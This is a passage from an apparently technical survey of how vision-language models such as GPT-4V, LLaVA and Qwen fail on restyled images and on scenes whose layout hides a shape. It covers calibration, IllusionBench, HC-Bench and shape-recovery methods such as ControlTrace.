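| Clutter supplies a false cue | GPT-4V finds paper trays and buttons in the TV picture | LLaVA sees a runway in a satellite photo of a port and answers "airport" |
| The scene suggests the answer | LLaVA infers a marker from other art supplies | LLaVA answers "opossum" for a bobcat because it is small, furry and in the woods at night |
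| Several options fit the picture | LLaVA picks a Post-it note from a collage that also contains a clipboard | Both models answer "person" for a man sitting in a chair, where the label is "chair" |

The types overlap, and the sorting relies on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect what produced the answers. Still, the errors in the table are hard to blame on restyling. ControlNet may make them more common, for instance by adding objects or removing the look of metal and plastic, but showing that would require counting errors before and after the edit.

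Han and colleagues conclude that both models are easily misled by "irrelevant factors in the image". This is a little harsh, because if the picture does contain both push pins and a marker, the push pins are irrelevant only because the label happens to be "marker". A person given the same picture and 65 options might also choose "push pin". Asking about the largest object, or accepting any visible object on the list, would distinguish this ambiguity from a failure to recognise something.

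In several unedited cases, GPT-4V also gave the wrong label but described the object correctly. It answered "table" for a picture that "clearly shows a wooden chair", "bird" for people walking on a pavement, and "person" for a guitar whose strings and tuning pegs it described correctly. The prompt may contribute to these errors because it requires the answer first, then the confidence score, and then the reasoning. GPT-4V writes one token at a time, so it produces the label before it describes the picture. Asking for the description first might prevent some of these errors, though Han and colleagues did not try it.

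### Why stated confidence does not expose the errors

A confidence score helps find errors only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. On the six restyled images, rejecting every GPT-4V answer with a score below 0.95 would have caught neither of its errors. Rejecting every answer below 1 would have caught both, but would also have rejected the correct answers for the calendar and the Post-it notes. LLaVA gave 0.8 for both of its errors and for two of its four correct answers.

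GPT-4V sometimes expressed doubt, but mostly when the image was visibly poor or the subject was medical. It gave confidence scores of only 0.75 to its correct answers for a noisy picture of a house, which it described as low-resolution and abstract, and a grainy night photograph of a coyote. Restyled images usually look clean, so a model may have little reason to lower its score even when the objects in them are hard to identify.

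The usual way to measure whether confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n answers into M groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group B_m, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

If GPT-4V had given a confidence of 0.95 for every restyled Office-Home image, its accuracy of 75.5% would mean an ECE of about 0.195. But even confidence scores with a low ECE may not show which answers are wrong. A model that always gives 0.75 and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its score is the same for right and wrong answers.

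*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured ECE on harder questions about images and video, with answers sorted into ten groups by confidence. On a test of image understanding across many disciplines, GPT-4.1 was right 65.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.321. If it was overconfident in every group, its average stated confidence was about 97%. OpenAI's o3, which can use images within its reasoning, did much better, with 73.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.047. Overconfidence therefore varies among vision-language models, though even o3 had an ECE of 0.242 on one of the mathematics tests.

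Images seem to make calibration worse for many models. Xuan and colleagues also tested models on problems that can be shown as an image or written as text, such as a function given as a graph or an equation. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.216 with the image and 0.131 with the text, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B had errors of 0.431 and 0.200. o3 was better calibrated with images, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.081 for text.

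*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence may have only a weak connection to what it has just written about the image. In its experiments, models wrote a visual analysis, then their reasoning, and then a separate confidence score for each. When parts of this text changed, the distribution of Qwen3-VL-8B's vision scores stayed almost the same, with a divergence of 0.1 or less, in roughly 64 to 73% of cases. Training meant to improve calibration made the score even less responsive, raising that share to between 70 and 79%.

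The information needed for a better confidence score may still exist inside the model. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated with internal confidence in two small models on degraded images, and its title gives the conclusion. A restyling test on an open model could therefore record the probability of each answer as well as the confidence the model states. With closed services, testers could instead ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

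### Why six cases give no error rates

GPT-4V and LLaVA each got four of the six displayed images right, even though GPT-4V's accuracy on random restyled Office-Home images was 13.7 points higher. The six are not a random sample, because Han and colleagues chose some to show what the models do well and others to show their limits. Even in a random sample of six, four correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 22% to 96%. None of the displayed images come from VLCS.

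Two of the 303 wrong answers are too few to show whether GPT-4V usually names a secondary object or usually misreads clutter. It would be better to draw about 200 errors at random and have two people sort them independently, at first without seeing the model's reasoning. If 30% were of one type, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. The sorters would need a category for images that no longer show the labelled object, and that category might be large.

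### Three explanations for the errors

Zhang and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their 15-model comparison, tried to find out where such errors come from. They considered three explanations:

- The model misunderstands the names of the classes.
- Its visual features do not contain enough information to tell the classes apart.
- It understands the names and extracts useful features, but has not learned which features go with which names. They call this a mapping deficiency.

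These explanations were tested mainly on medical scans, skin lesions and drawings of molecules, where most models performed close to random guessing. None of the images were ControlNet edits, and subjects such as metastatic lymph nodes are much less familiar than a television. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about restyled images.

To test whether the models misunderstood the class names, Zhang and colleagues added background information to the prompt. For skin lesions, it described what each of the seven conditions looks like. The effect varied widely. LLaVA gained 25.8 points on skin lesions but lost 4.6 points on average over nine datasets. GPT-4V lost 18.5 points on average in the 2024 version of the study, while Gemini gained 3.7. (The 2025 version gives different changes, but it appears to compare the old results for the longer prompt with new baselines from later models.)

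Zhang and colleagues take the lack of a general improvement as evidence that misunderstood names are not the main problem, but the longer prompt may also have led GPT-4V to decline to choose more often, which would hide any improvement in understanding. With that prompt, GPT-4V scored 2.3% on a question with only two options, active or inactive, where guessing would score 50%. A model that scores that low must either know the answer and reverse it or choose neither option. The second is much more likely, since Han and colleagues saw GPT-4V decline to confirm either option for a molecule because the picture alone was not enough to decide.

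A second test supports their conclusion better. GPT-4o wrote questions about the prompts, other models answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL scored between 9.0 and 10, compared with 3 or less when their answers were shuffled. These two models evidently understood the text, but the test didn't measure whether they could connect a phrase like "irregular borders" with a picture.

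### What the visual features contain

To test the visual features, Zhang and colleagues used a linear probe. They took the feature vector z that CLIP produces for an image, left CLIP unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on labelled examples. The classifier learns a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class and picks the class with the highest value of

w_k · z + b_k

If such a simple classifier succeeds, the features must already contain the information needed to separate the classes. The table shows the probe's results alongside zero-shot results and the best earlier result Zhang and colleagues list for each dataset.

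| Dataset | Probe on CLIP | CLIP, zero-shot | GPT-4 | Gemini | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 84.0% | 21.9% | 53.0% | 41.0% | 96.5% |
| Molecules (DrugOOD Assay) | 76.0% | 29.2% | 42.1% | 50.5% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | 74.0% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 7.8% | 29.4% |
| Satellite images (Fmow) | 100% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 26.8% | 38.0% |

The probe did far better than any of the zero-shot models, so CLIP's features seem to contain much more information than its zero-shot answers reflect. But two of the probe results look too high. A linear classifier on a general-purpose encoder is unlikely to score 100% on satellite images when the best specialised method reached 38.0%. Those probes probably ran on an easier version of the task, perhaps with fewer classes, which would exaggerate the gap. The results for skin lesions and molecules are more believable.

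Unlike the other models, the probe also had labelled training examples. It shows that the information is present, but not that a language model could easily use it. For GPT-4 and Gemini, whose features are not public, the argument depends on the assumption that their encoders are at least as good as CLIP's.

Larger encoders did not reliably improve accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP models of several sizes on five datasets, including Office-Home. Accuracy clearly fell as model size increased on the wildlife photograph and car interior datasets.

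### Evidence for a mapping problem

Zhang and colleagues favour the mapping deficiency because they found little support for the other two explanations and because a few labelled examples in the prompt improved accuracy on some tasks. On a simplified version of a four-way chest X-ray task, eight examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.3% to 84.3%. On skin lesions, they raised Gemini's from 53.3% to 75.6%. On molecules, neither model improved consistently. The encoder had not changed, so the gains must have come from better use of features the models already had. The examples may have linked those features to names, but they may also have clarified the task or the expected form of the answer.

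*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that GPT-4V and LLaVA did much worse than CLIP on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, even though many such models use CLIP as their encoder. The models contained information about the class but could use it only after enough training on that class. Accuracy was closely related to how often a class appeared in training, and with sufficient data the models matched leading classifiers. LLaVA also scored 10 points below CLIP on restyled Office-Home, which is consistent with these findings.

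*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found that a vision-language model can fail to recognise a concept that its vision and language parts have both already learned, if the concept is missing from the paired images and text used to connect the two parts.

A mapping failure could arise where the encoder connects to the language model, or many layers later. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) traced visual information through each layer of the language model. The language model refined this information, and its best internal representations compared well with those of strong vision encoders, but some of the visual information inside it made perception worse.

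Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the encoder's features, on the output of the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, and on the language model's own output, and compared them with the final answer. The same method could separate these possibilities for restyled images. A researcher could train the probes on unedited Office-Home photographs and test them on the restyled versions. If the encoder probe lost as much accuracy as LLaVA did, the new style would have disrupted the encoder's features. If the encoder probe kept its accuracy while the answers got worse, the errors would arise later, in the connecting layer or the language model.

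Weak features remain a serious possible cause of errors on restyled images. CLIP has no language model to misuse its features, but it still lost 5.6 points on restyled Office-Home. That drop could come from objects lost in restyling or from features that depend on colour and texture. None of the three explanations fits the marker picture well. If the push pins were there, GPT-4V recognised them, knew their name and matched the two correctly, but the label named a different object.

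### Whether labelled examples help

In-context examples are labelled images placed in the prompt before the test image. They change none of the model's parameters, which makes them attractive for closed models such as GPT-4V. The hard case is when the examples come from a different domain than the test image, such as another hospital or another camera location. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples helped almost as much as ones from the same domain. The 2024 version gives some of the gains over the zero-shot score, in percentage points:

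| Dataset | Model | Examples | From the same domain | From another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife (iWildCam) | GPT-4V | 2 | +14.6 | +16.2 |
| Wildlife (iWildCam) | GPT-4V | 8 | +36.6 | +28.8 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | GPT-4V | 8 | +20.3 | +13.9 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Gemini | 8 | +18.2 | +18.2 |

Han and colleagues also had some success with examples from another domain. They reduced each dataset to two classes, gave GPT-4V one labelled image from each class, and asked about a third image from a different source. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on tumour images, 8.4% on chest X-rays for COVID-19, 2.4% on molecules and 16.7% on NIH-Chest. They ran this experiment only on medical and molecular images, not on restyled ones.

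In one of their X-ray cases, GPT-4V wrongly answered "pneumonia" without examples and correctly answered "normal" with two examples, stating a confidence of 0.85 both times.

In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini a single random example from another domain. Accuracy fell on all four medical datasets, for example from 52.8% to 44.5% on COVID-19 X-rays and from 32.6% to 25.7% on skin lesions. Choosing the example most similar to the test image, as measured by CLIP, helped on tumour images but not on the other three datasets. The best results came from first retraining the encoder on labelled images from the source domains. This raised accuracy on skin lesions to 40.9%, but it removed much of the convenience of a method that was supposed to need no training.

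Zhou and colleagues also estimated how well the model could do if it were always given the best example. They tried 50 different examples with each of 77 tumour images, and for 73 of the images at least one example led to the right answer. This is weak evidence of real potential, because the question has only two options and a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 tries.

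The number and balance of the examples may explain why the two groups disagree. Zhang and colleagues used at least two examples and balanced them across classes, while a single example shows only one class and may push the model towards that answer. Their own tests show that balance can matter. With eight examples split evenly between two sets of classes, Gemini scored 82.8% on the four-way X-ray task, but with a 7:1 split it scored between 69.9% and 73.2%. GPT-4 was less consistent, scoring 91.7% with the even split but 95.8% and 95.0% with two of the four uneven splits.

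Restyled examples in a prompt could also teach a model a false link between style and class. If the prompt shows a watercolour kettle and a cartoon clock, the model may associate watercolour with kettles. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each class with one domain in the examples and reversing the pairs in the test. On coloured digits, two such examples cut GPT-4's accuracy from 89.6% to 49.0%, and with eight it was still below the original level, at 80.3%. Gemini's accuracy rose on the same test, from 46.9% to 64.1% with two examples. The safest design would show every class in every style, but for Office-Home even one example per class adds 65 images to each prompt. If a picture contains both a marker and push pins, adding more examples will not make clear which one the label refers to.

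## Images whose layout forms a second object

ControlNet can restyle a kettle so that it still looks like a kettle up close, but it can also arrange a scene so that its layout forms a second object. The researcher supplies a black-and-white shape, such as the silhouette of a cat, and a prompt that names only a scene, such as "medieval village". The generator draws a village whose roofs, walls and shadows match the light and dark areas of the silhouette. Viewers see houses up close and a cat from across the room.

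When a village is laid out in the shape of a cat, the correct label is "cat", although the picture contains no fur, whiskers or paws. A model can't find the answer by recognising a texture or a single part, and it may answer "village" because the picture does show one. Conditioning strength controls the difficulty. If it is too low, the cat disappears, and if it is too high, the village becomes an obvious silhouette of a cat.

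### IllusionBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) presents IllusionBench, a test of 32,505 such images. (*IllusionBench*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, presents an unrelated test of visual illusions with the same name.) The *Hidden in Plain Sight* test combines every shape with 11 scenes: ocean, forest, cloud, sand dunes, origami, underwater, city, medieval village, bazaar, museum and Times Square. Each combination appears at several conditioning strengths, so the first set has 48 shapes × 11 scenes × 13 strengths = 6,864 images.

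| Set | Images | Classes | Shapes | Strengths | Annotators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 6,864 | 16 | 48 | 13 | 95.6% |
| Logos | 5,577 | 21 brands | 39 | 13 | 97.2% |
| Icons | 20,064 | 6 broad categories | 456 | 4 | 96.8% |

The icon set asks for a category such as "animal", so an owl and a turtle share a label despite their different outlines.

The accuracy figures come from 60 people who labelled random samples, though the appendix gives 106 participants, with 35 per set and two labels for each sampled image. Hemmat and colleagues warn that these figures only confirm that people can see the shapes and are not meant for direct comparison with the models. The annotators had read instructions with solved examples and had to pass a ten-image trial first, while a model had only its prompt. The gap between 96% and a model's score therefore overstates the difference in visual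 ability by an unknown amount.

For N images, where image i has the shape class c_i, the main measure is

shape recall = (number of answers that contain c_i) / N

Scene recall is calculated the same way, using the name of the scene. An answer like "a village in the shape of a cat" would count towards both shape and scene recall, so a model doesn't have to choose between them. In the zero-shot test, however, the prompt listed all the shapes and scenes as options and asked for a single word, so a model that recognised both had to leave one out. The prompt explained that parts of the background form a shape and asked for that shape, so "village" is still a wrong answer, but a model that gives it may have recognised the cat.

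### Shape recall without examples

The zero-shot test covered 14 models from 2024 or earlier. Hemmat and colleagues first checked whether each model could name the plain black-and-white shapes, and scored it only on images made from shapes it had named correctly. Low scores therefore cannot be due to a model failing to recognize a brand's logo or the outline of a guitar. The table shows some results from their leaderboard, with two rates expected from guessing for comparison.

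| Model | Objects | Logos | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 31.5% | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 26.6% | 25.9% | 11.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 23.4% | 26.9% | 11.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 19.9% | 25.7% | 1.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 13.1% | 19.9% | 4.7% |
| Guessing among the shapes | 6.3% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Guessing from the whole list | 3.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |

Most of the 14 models scored between 10% and 30%, but all of them scored above 30% on Stylized-ImageNet, an older test in which one misleading texture covers the whole picture. Scene recall was higher than shape recall for nearly every model and set.

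On the icon images, 12 of the 14 models scored below 16.7%, the rate for picking one of the six categories at random. The most likely reason is that they often answered with the name of a scene.

The paper's text and the leaderboard differ on the two leading models. According to the text, GPT-4o beat the open models on all three sets and beat Gemini on two. The leaderboard shows the reverse, with GPT-4o behind several open models on logos, so the text may have swapped the names.

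### Examples in the prompt

Hemmat and colleagues tested whether models do better after seeing a few solved examples. They used five models that accept several images in one prompt and four tasks that differ in what the examples contain.

| Task | Test image's scene among the examples | Test image's shape among the examples |
|---|---|---|
| ICL1 | no | no |
| ICL2 | no | yes |
| ICL3 | yes | no |
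| ICL4 | yes, in a separate image | yes, in a separate image |

The prompts contained up to eight examples, but more examples did not reliably help, and the models kept naming the scene. If a model had learned to look for the overall layout, even ICL1 should have improved its shape recall. Including the right shape left most models' shape recall unchanged or lowered it. Four wordings of the prompt and three orderings of the examples gave similar results on the logo set, so an unlucky choice of prompt is unlikely to explain these results.

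LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, was an apparent exception, reaching 97.9% on ICL2 and 99.9% on ICL4 with one example. But that example had the same label as the test image, and the model almost certainly copied it. With four examples, its shape recall was often close to zero because it wrote descriptions, such as one of a natural scene with a large rock formation, instead of one-word answers. Both results therefore provide little evidence about whether it could see the shape.

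### Fine-tuning CLIP on other scenes

Hemmat and colleagues also trained CLIP to recognise the 16 object classes. The training images showed clouds, forests, oceans, origami and sand dunes, and the test images showed the other six scenes. No shape image appeared in both groups, so CLIP had to recognise a new outline of a known class in a new kind of scene.

Without training, CLIP did very badly except on museum scenes, where the generator had sometimes turned the shape into a sculpture. Training only a prompt gave 13.6% accuracy, and training only the final projection layer of the image encoder gave 22.4%. Training the whole encoder with a method that also uses blends of two images raised accuracy to 73.0%.

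These results show where the problem lies more clearly than a chatbot's answers can. In the 15-model comparison, CLIP's features seemed good enough to tell skin lesions apart. Here the best result with the encoder's main layers unchanged was only 22.4%, so CLIP's usual features do not separate the hidden shapes well. The network can learn features that do, with about an hour of training on one graphics processor. The CLIP model tested had a ResNet-50 encoder, which is smaller than the encoders in most vision-language models. The retrained model covers only 16 classes, and the experiment did not test whether it could find a hidden shape of a new class.

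### Preferring shape and being able to see it

Researchers had studied shape and texture in image models long before IllusionBench. The usual test, called cue conflict, gives an object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People score about 96%. A standard ResNet-50 classifier scores 22%, so it would usually answer "elephant". *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from 52.9% to 73.8% on multiple-choice questions for a wide range of vision-language models. CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in many of them, scored about 60%.

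The wording of the prompt can shift a model's preference for shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues varied the prompt for the open model InternVL-Chat 1.1 and moved its shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy. Pushing models towards texture was easier than pushing them towards shape. Instructions had a similarly limited effect on people, who still had a shape bias of about 70% when told to ignore the shape.

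The encoder's features seem to contain both shape and texture cues, but the language model's answer reflects only one. Gavrikov and colleagues measured the probability of each option in three open models and found that almost all of it went to a single answer. For one version of LLaVA-NeXT, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The low-confidence second choice is therefore an unreliable indicator of the cue missing from the answer.

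GPT-4V's accuracy was unusually low, partly because it refused to answer 131 of 1,280 questions (about 10%), while other models refused less than 1%. On restyled Office-Home images, 31% of GPT-4V's answers were missing. Refusals at a rate of about 10% could explain some of those missing answers, but probably not most.

Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture. It doesn't measure how many answers match, so a model with a strong preference for shape can still miss most shapes, such as a cat made of houses. For example, a model that names the shape in 600 of 1,200 images and the texture in 200 has a shape bias of 75%, and so does a model that names the shape in 6 and the texture in 2. Shape recall, the percentage of all images in which the model names the shape, is 50% for the first model and 0.5% for the second.

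*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tests shape recognition without using object names. Its dataset, LAS&T, contains shapes cut automatically from photographs. Many of these shapes are irregular blobs with no name. Each test picture has four panels, and the model must say which of the other three contains the same shape as the first. Guessing scores 33%. The table gives accuracy on 500 pictures per condition.

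| Shape and background | Rotated | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best vision-language model | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White shape on black | no | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain colours | yes | 90% | 94% | 76% |
| Textured | no | 78% | 89% | 48% |
| Textured | yes | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| Textured, outlines of known objects | yes | 77% | 91% | 46% |

People scored close to 100% in every condition. After correcting for guessing, Gemini recognised about 37% of the rotated, textured shapes, and the best model recognised about 69%. The models made almost no mistakes with white shapes on black, so they could follow the task. Texture and rotation caused the errors, and outlines of familiar objects were easier to recognise than nameless shapes.

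Eppel and colleagues suspect that the models match shapes through descriptions such as "bulky" or "like a bird", which change when the texture changes. In a control that supports this, Gemini described each panel separately and a second model chose from the descriptions alone. Accuracy on the rotated, textured shapes was 68%, ten points higher than when Gemini compared the panels directly. Small networks trained from scratch on the matching task reached about 100%, so the task doesn't require a large model. As with CLIP on IllusionBench, training on the task itself closed most or all of the gap.

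### A visual diet modelled on childhood

Training a model on images with hidden shapes makes it better at recognizing them. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried to get the same benefit without using any such images. Newborns' vision is blurred and pale, with little contrast, and it sharpens over years. Lu and colleagues used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to degrade ordinary training photographs to match each age in turn, so the network started with poor images and finished with clear ones.

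Blur and colour follow simple schedules. For contrast, the method splits each image into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies are broad light and dark areas and high frequencies are fine detail. It then deletes every component weaker than a threshold:

T_t = P_max · β · (1 − C_t) / max(|t/λ|, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest component, C_t is human contrast sensitivity at age t in months on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ set how strict the threshold is and how fast it falls. When C_t reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the whole image remains.

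Contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. In one set of experiments, the shape bias was 34% with normal training, 41% with blur alone, 73% with contrast alone and 85% with all three degradations. Presenting the same degradations in random order gave a weaker shape bias. *Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes* applies a related idea to video, with training that moves from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp.

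On IllusionBench's object set, the version of the trained ResNet-50 that most favoured shape reached 36.2% shape recall and 20.1% scene recall, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 8.7% shape recall. A third ResNet-50, trained on images with swapped textures, had one of the higher shape biases on cue-conflict images but only 14.3% shape recall. This confirms that the older shape-bias score does not predict success on hidden shapes.

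Lu and colleagues also report that their small network beat the large vision-language models. They measured 15.2% for GPT-4o, but the leaderboard gives it 35.1%, which would reduce the network's lead over GPT-4o to one point. The leaderboard drops shapes that a model can't name in plain form, and this could explain part of the difference between the two scores. It could explain all of it only if GPT-4o failed on 57% of the plain silhouettes, which is hard to believe. The prompt, the answer options or the version of GPT-4o probably differed as well.

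### HC-Bench and shrinking the image

A person who can't see the hidden cat may step back or squint. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tries the equivalent on vision-language models. Li, Cai and Wang are a different group from the ones behind ControlNet++ and LAION-C. Their test, HC-Bench, has 112 generated scenes, half with a hidden object and half with hidden text in Latin or other scripts, such as Chinese. They kept the conditioning strength between 1.2 and 1.4 because they found that people could not see the hidden content below that range and that the pictures looked unnatural above it.

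Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaVA-1.5, scored between 0% and 5.4% when asked what the image contained and whether anything was hidden in it. Asking directly whether the image contained a specific object, such as a cat silhouette, hardly helped, and the best score was 10.7%. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast, or giving them solved examples, made almost no difference.

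Li and colleagues then shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels and asked again. Scores rose to between 91% and 100%. LLaVA-1.5 went from 0% to 91% on text and 98% on objects. Changing the brightness and contrast of the full-size image almost never worked.

Shrinking helps because it averages neighbouring pixels. If a 512-pixel-wide image is reduced to 64 pixels wide, each new pixel is roughly the average of an 8×8 block. A window six pixels wide blends into the wall around it, while a cat 240 pixels wide is still 30 pixels wide. The result is close to the original silhouette, which the models can name.

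If these scores are right, the models in HC-Bench can recognise a cat's outline but can't use the broad pattern when fine detail is present, even though the full-size image contains all the information in the small one. This agrees with the results for CLIP on IllusionBench. A failure on the full-size image therefore should not count as evidence that a model can't recognise shapes at all.

### Three tests of the same images

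Two later studies repeated the shrinking experiment on HC-Bench and got very different results. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, July 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only the 84 images with objects or Latin text. The table compares both with Li and colleagues' result for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Model | Original, objects | Original, text | Shrunk, objects | Shrunk, text |
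|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.6% | 1.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 28.6% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6% | 3.6% | 28.6% | 50.0% |

The last two rows use images reduced to 64 pixels. Shrinking the images cut Qwen2-VL-2B's overall score from 17.0% to 2.7%. Chen and Soydaner think that such a small image gives this model's encoder too little to work with. That is plausible, because models in this family divide an image into patches, and a smaller image produces fewer. In Liu and colleagues' timing test, the whole input, including the question, took 384 tokens with the full-size image and 85 with a 40-pixel one. The best size also depended on the content. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read hidden text best at 85 pixels (57.1%) and recognized objects best at 40 or 64.

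Resolution can't fully explain the gap between the two 7B models, and the marking rules also differed. Li and colleagues had people check the answers and accepted a general category for objects, so "cathedral" would count as correct for Cologne Cathedral. Liu and colleagues automatically matched answers against the target name, and 20 of their 56 objects are not common nouns (named buildings, for example). Even if the strict rule had wrongly rejected all 20, correcting this would raise the score on shrunken objects from 16 of 56 to at most 36 of 56, or 64%, still far below 96%. Li and colleagues, unlike Liu and colleagues, also allowed a follow-up question that contained the answer. The models also differed, so the cause of the gap remains unknown, but scoring over 90% after shrinking is clearly not a general property of vision-language models.

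### When any of seven answers counts

Instead of shrinking each image, Chen and Soydaner make seven versions of it: the original, one with more contrast, one with closed outlines, three that separate figure from background, and one with heavy blur. The model answers the same question about each version. On HC-Bench, this raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 17.0% to 98.2%.

The 98.2% counts an image as correct if any of the seven answers is right. Seven tries help even when the views add nothing. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of being right, at least one would be right with probability

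1 − (1 − 0.17)^7 ≈ 73%

Reaching 98.2% this way would require about 44% accuracy on each view, so the views probably do reveal hidden content. But a user who doesn't know the answer gets up to seven different answers and can't tell which is right.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters on FreqBlind, a new test of 6,000 images that hides each of 50 outlines and 50 four-letter words in 20 scenes at three strengths. They made their own version of the seven views and took the most common answer. For hidden outlines, that answer was right 19.4% of the time, while at least one of the seven answers was right 45.1% of the time. The first figure estimates how useful the method is in practice, and the second shows how accurate it could become with a better way of choosing among the answers.

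Choosing is easier when the possible answers are known in advance. Chen and Soydaner's main system compares views of an image with the same views of stored templates, and learns which views to rely on. It is meant for content moderation, to catch slurs and hate symbols that people hide in harmless-looking scenes. On a test that also included hidden digits as harmless decoys, it reached 93.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless images), compared with 79.5% for a version trained on the original view alone. However, it can't identify a symbol that has no stored template.

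### One question, two wordings

The wording of the question can matter as much as the processing of the image. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on HC-Bench with two questions. The first, Li and colleagues' own, was what is in the image and whether any text is hidden there. For the second, Liu and colleagues stated that the image contains a hidden word and asked for that word only.

For one method, SMSP, the new question raised the text score from 10.7% to 42.9% (from 3 of the 28 images to 12). SMSP gives the model the original image and three blurred copies at different scales, and these images were the same for both questions. At least nine of its 25 text failures under the first question were therefore not failures to extract the letters. A plausible reason for the increase is that the first question lets the model describe the scene and stop, or answer that there is no text. SMSP's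 object score stayed at 19.6%, and the scores for shrunken images changed by no more than 7.2 points.

Because the second wording reveals that something is there, Liu and colleagues ran another test in which the model could answer "none". SMSP identified 3.9% of the outlines hidden at the weakest strength, compared with 12.7% when it had to name something. It also reported hidden objects in 9.0% of ordinary photographs.

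A model can use its knowledge of language to fill in letters that the image does not show clearly. Liu and colleagues replaced 25 real words with anagrams in the same font, and accuracy dropped by 23 to 35 points for the four methods they compared. Part of the drop may come from the new arrangement of the letters, but the models probably often recognise part of a word and guess the rest. Scores on hidden text therefore overstate how well a model sees the shapes.

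### Recovering the hidden shape

ControlTrace, Liu and colleagues' own method, tries to reverse the generator. A network with 8.4 million parameters takes the finished scene and predicts the greyscale shape that guided it. A vision-language model then names the recovered shape. For a predicted shape ĝ and the true shape c, the training loss is

L = L_rec + 0.25 · L_grad + 0.5 · L_edge

L_rec = average |ĝ − c| + 1 − cos(ĝ, c)

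L_rec compares the brightness of the two shapes, L_grad compares the sharpness of their boundaries, and L_edge compares the positions of their edges. The network trained on 9,600 pairs of scenes and shapes, none of which appear in FreqBlind. The table gives results on FreqBlind with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Method | Outlines | Outlines at the weakest strength | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6.3% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
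| Shrinking to 40 pixels | 19.4% | 2.8% | 53.6% |
| SMSP | 33.3% | 12.7% | 63.4% |
| Seven views, most common answer | 19.4% | 2.9% | 23.0% |
| Seven views, any correct answer | 45.1% | 19.2% | 43.0% |
| ControlTrace | 60.2% | 45.4% | 61.6% |

ControlTrace's advantage is largest for faint outlines, and it adds only 7.4 milliseconds per image. It is no better than SMSP on words. The weakest strength tested is 1.0, which is below the range where Li and colleagues thought people could see the hidden shape, though Hemmat and colleagues' annotators still did well at strengths down to 0.75. Visibility evidently also depends on the shape and the settings, so some of the faint outlines may be hard for people as well.

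The gain comes from using knowledge of how the generator hides objects. With a different ControlNet trained for the same purpose, ControlTrace recognised only 4.8% of the outlines, while SMSP recognised 22.6%. Liu and colleagues used FreqBlind results to choose among versions of their network, which probably inflates the scores a little.

False alarms limit ControlTrace's use as a filter. When it was allowed to answer "none", it found 36.3% of the faintest outlines but also reported an outline in 5.3% of ordinary photographs. If 100 of every 100,000 images hid such a faint outline, it would find about 36 of them and raise about 5,300 false alarms.

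## Separating style, background and synthetic origin

A ControlNet watercolour differs from its source photograph in style and often in background, and it is entirely synthetic, so a drop in accuracy can have several causes. Researchers have studied these causes with edits that change fewer things at once, although none changes only one.

| Method | The object | The surroundings | What the generator draws |
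|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet restyling | redrawn in a new style | redrawn, sometimes with new contents | everything |
| Telling an image editor to change the style | repainted | repainted | everything |
| New background | original pixels kept | replaced | the background |
| Object removal | erased | kept | a patch where the object was |
| Generated copy of a photograph | a new example of the same object | a new, similar scene | everything |
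| Selecting unusual photographs | real | real | nothing |

### Painting styles

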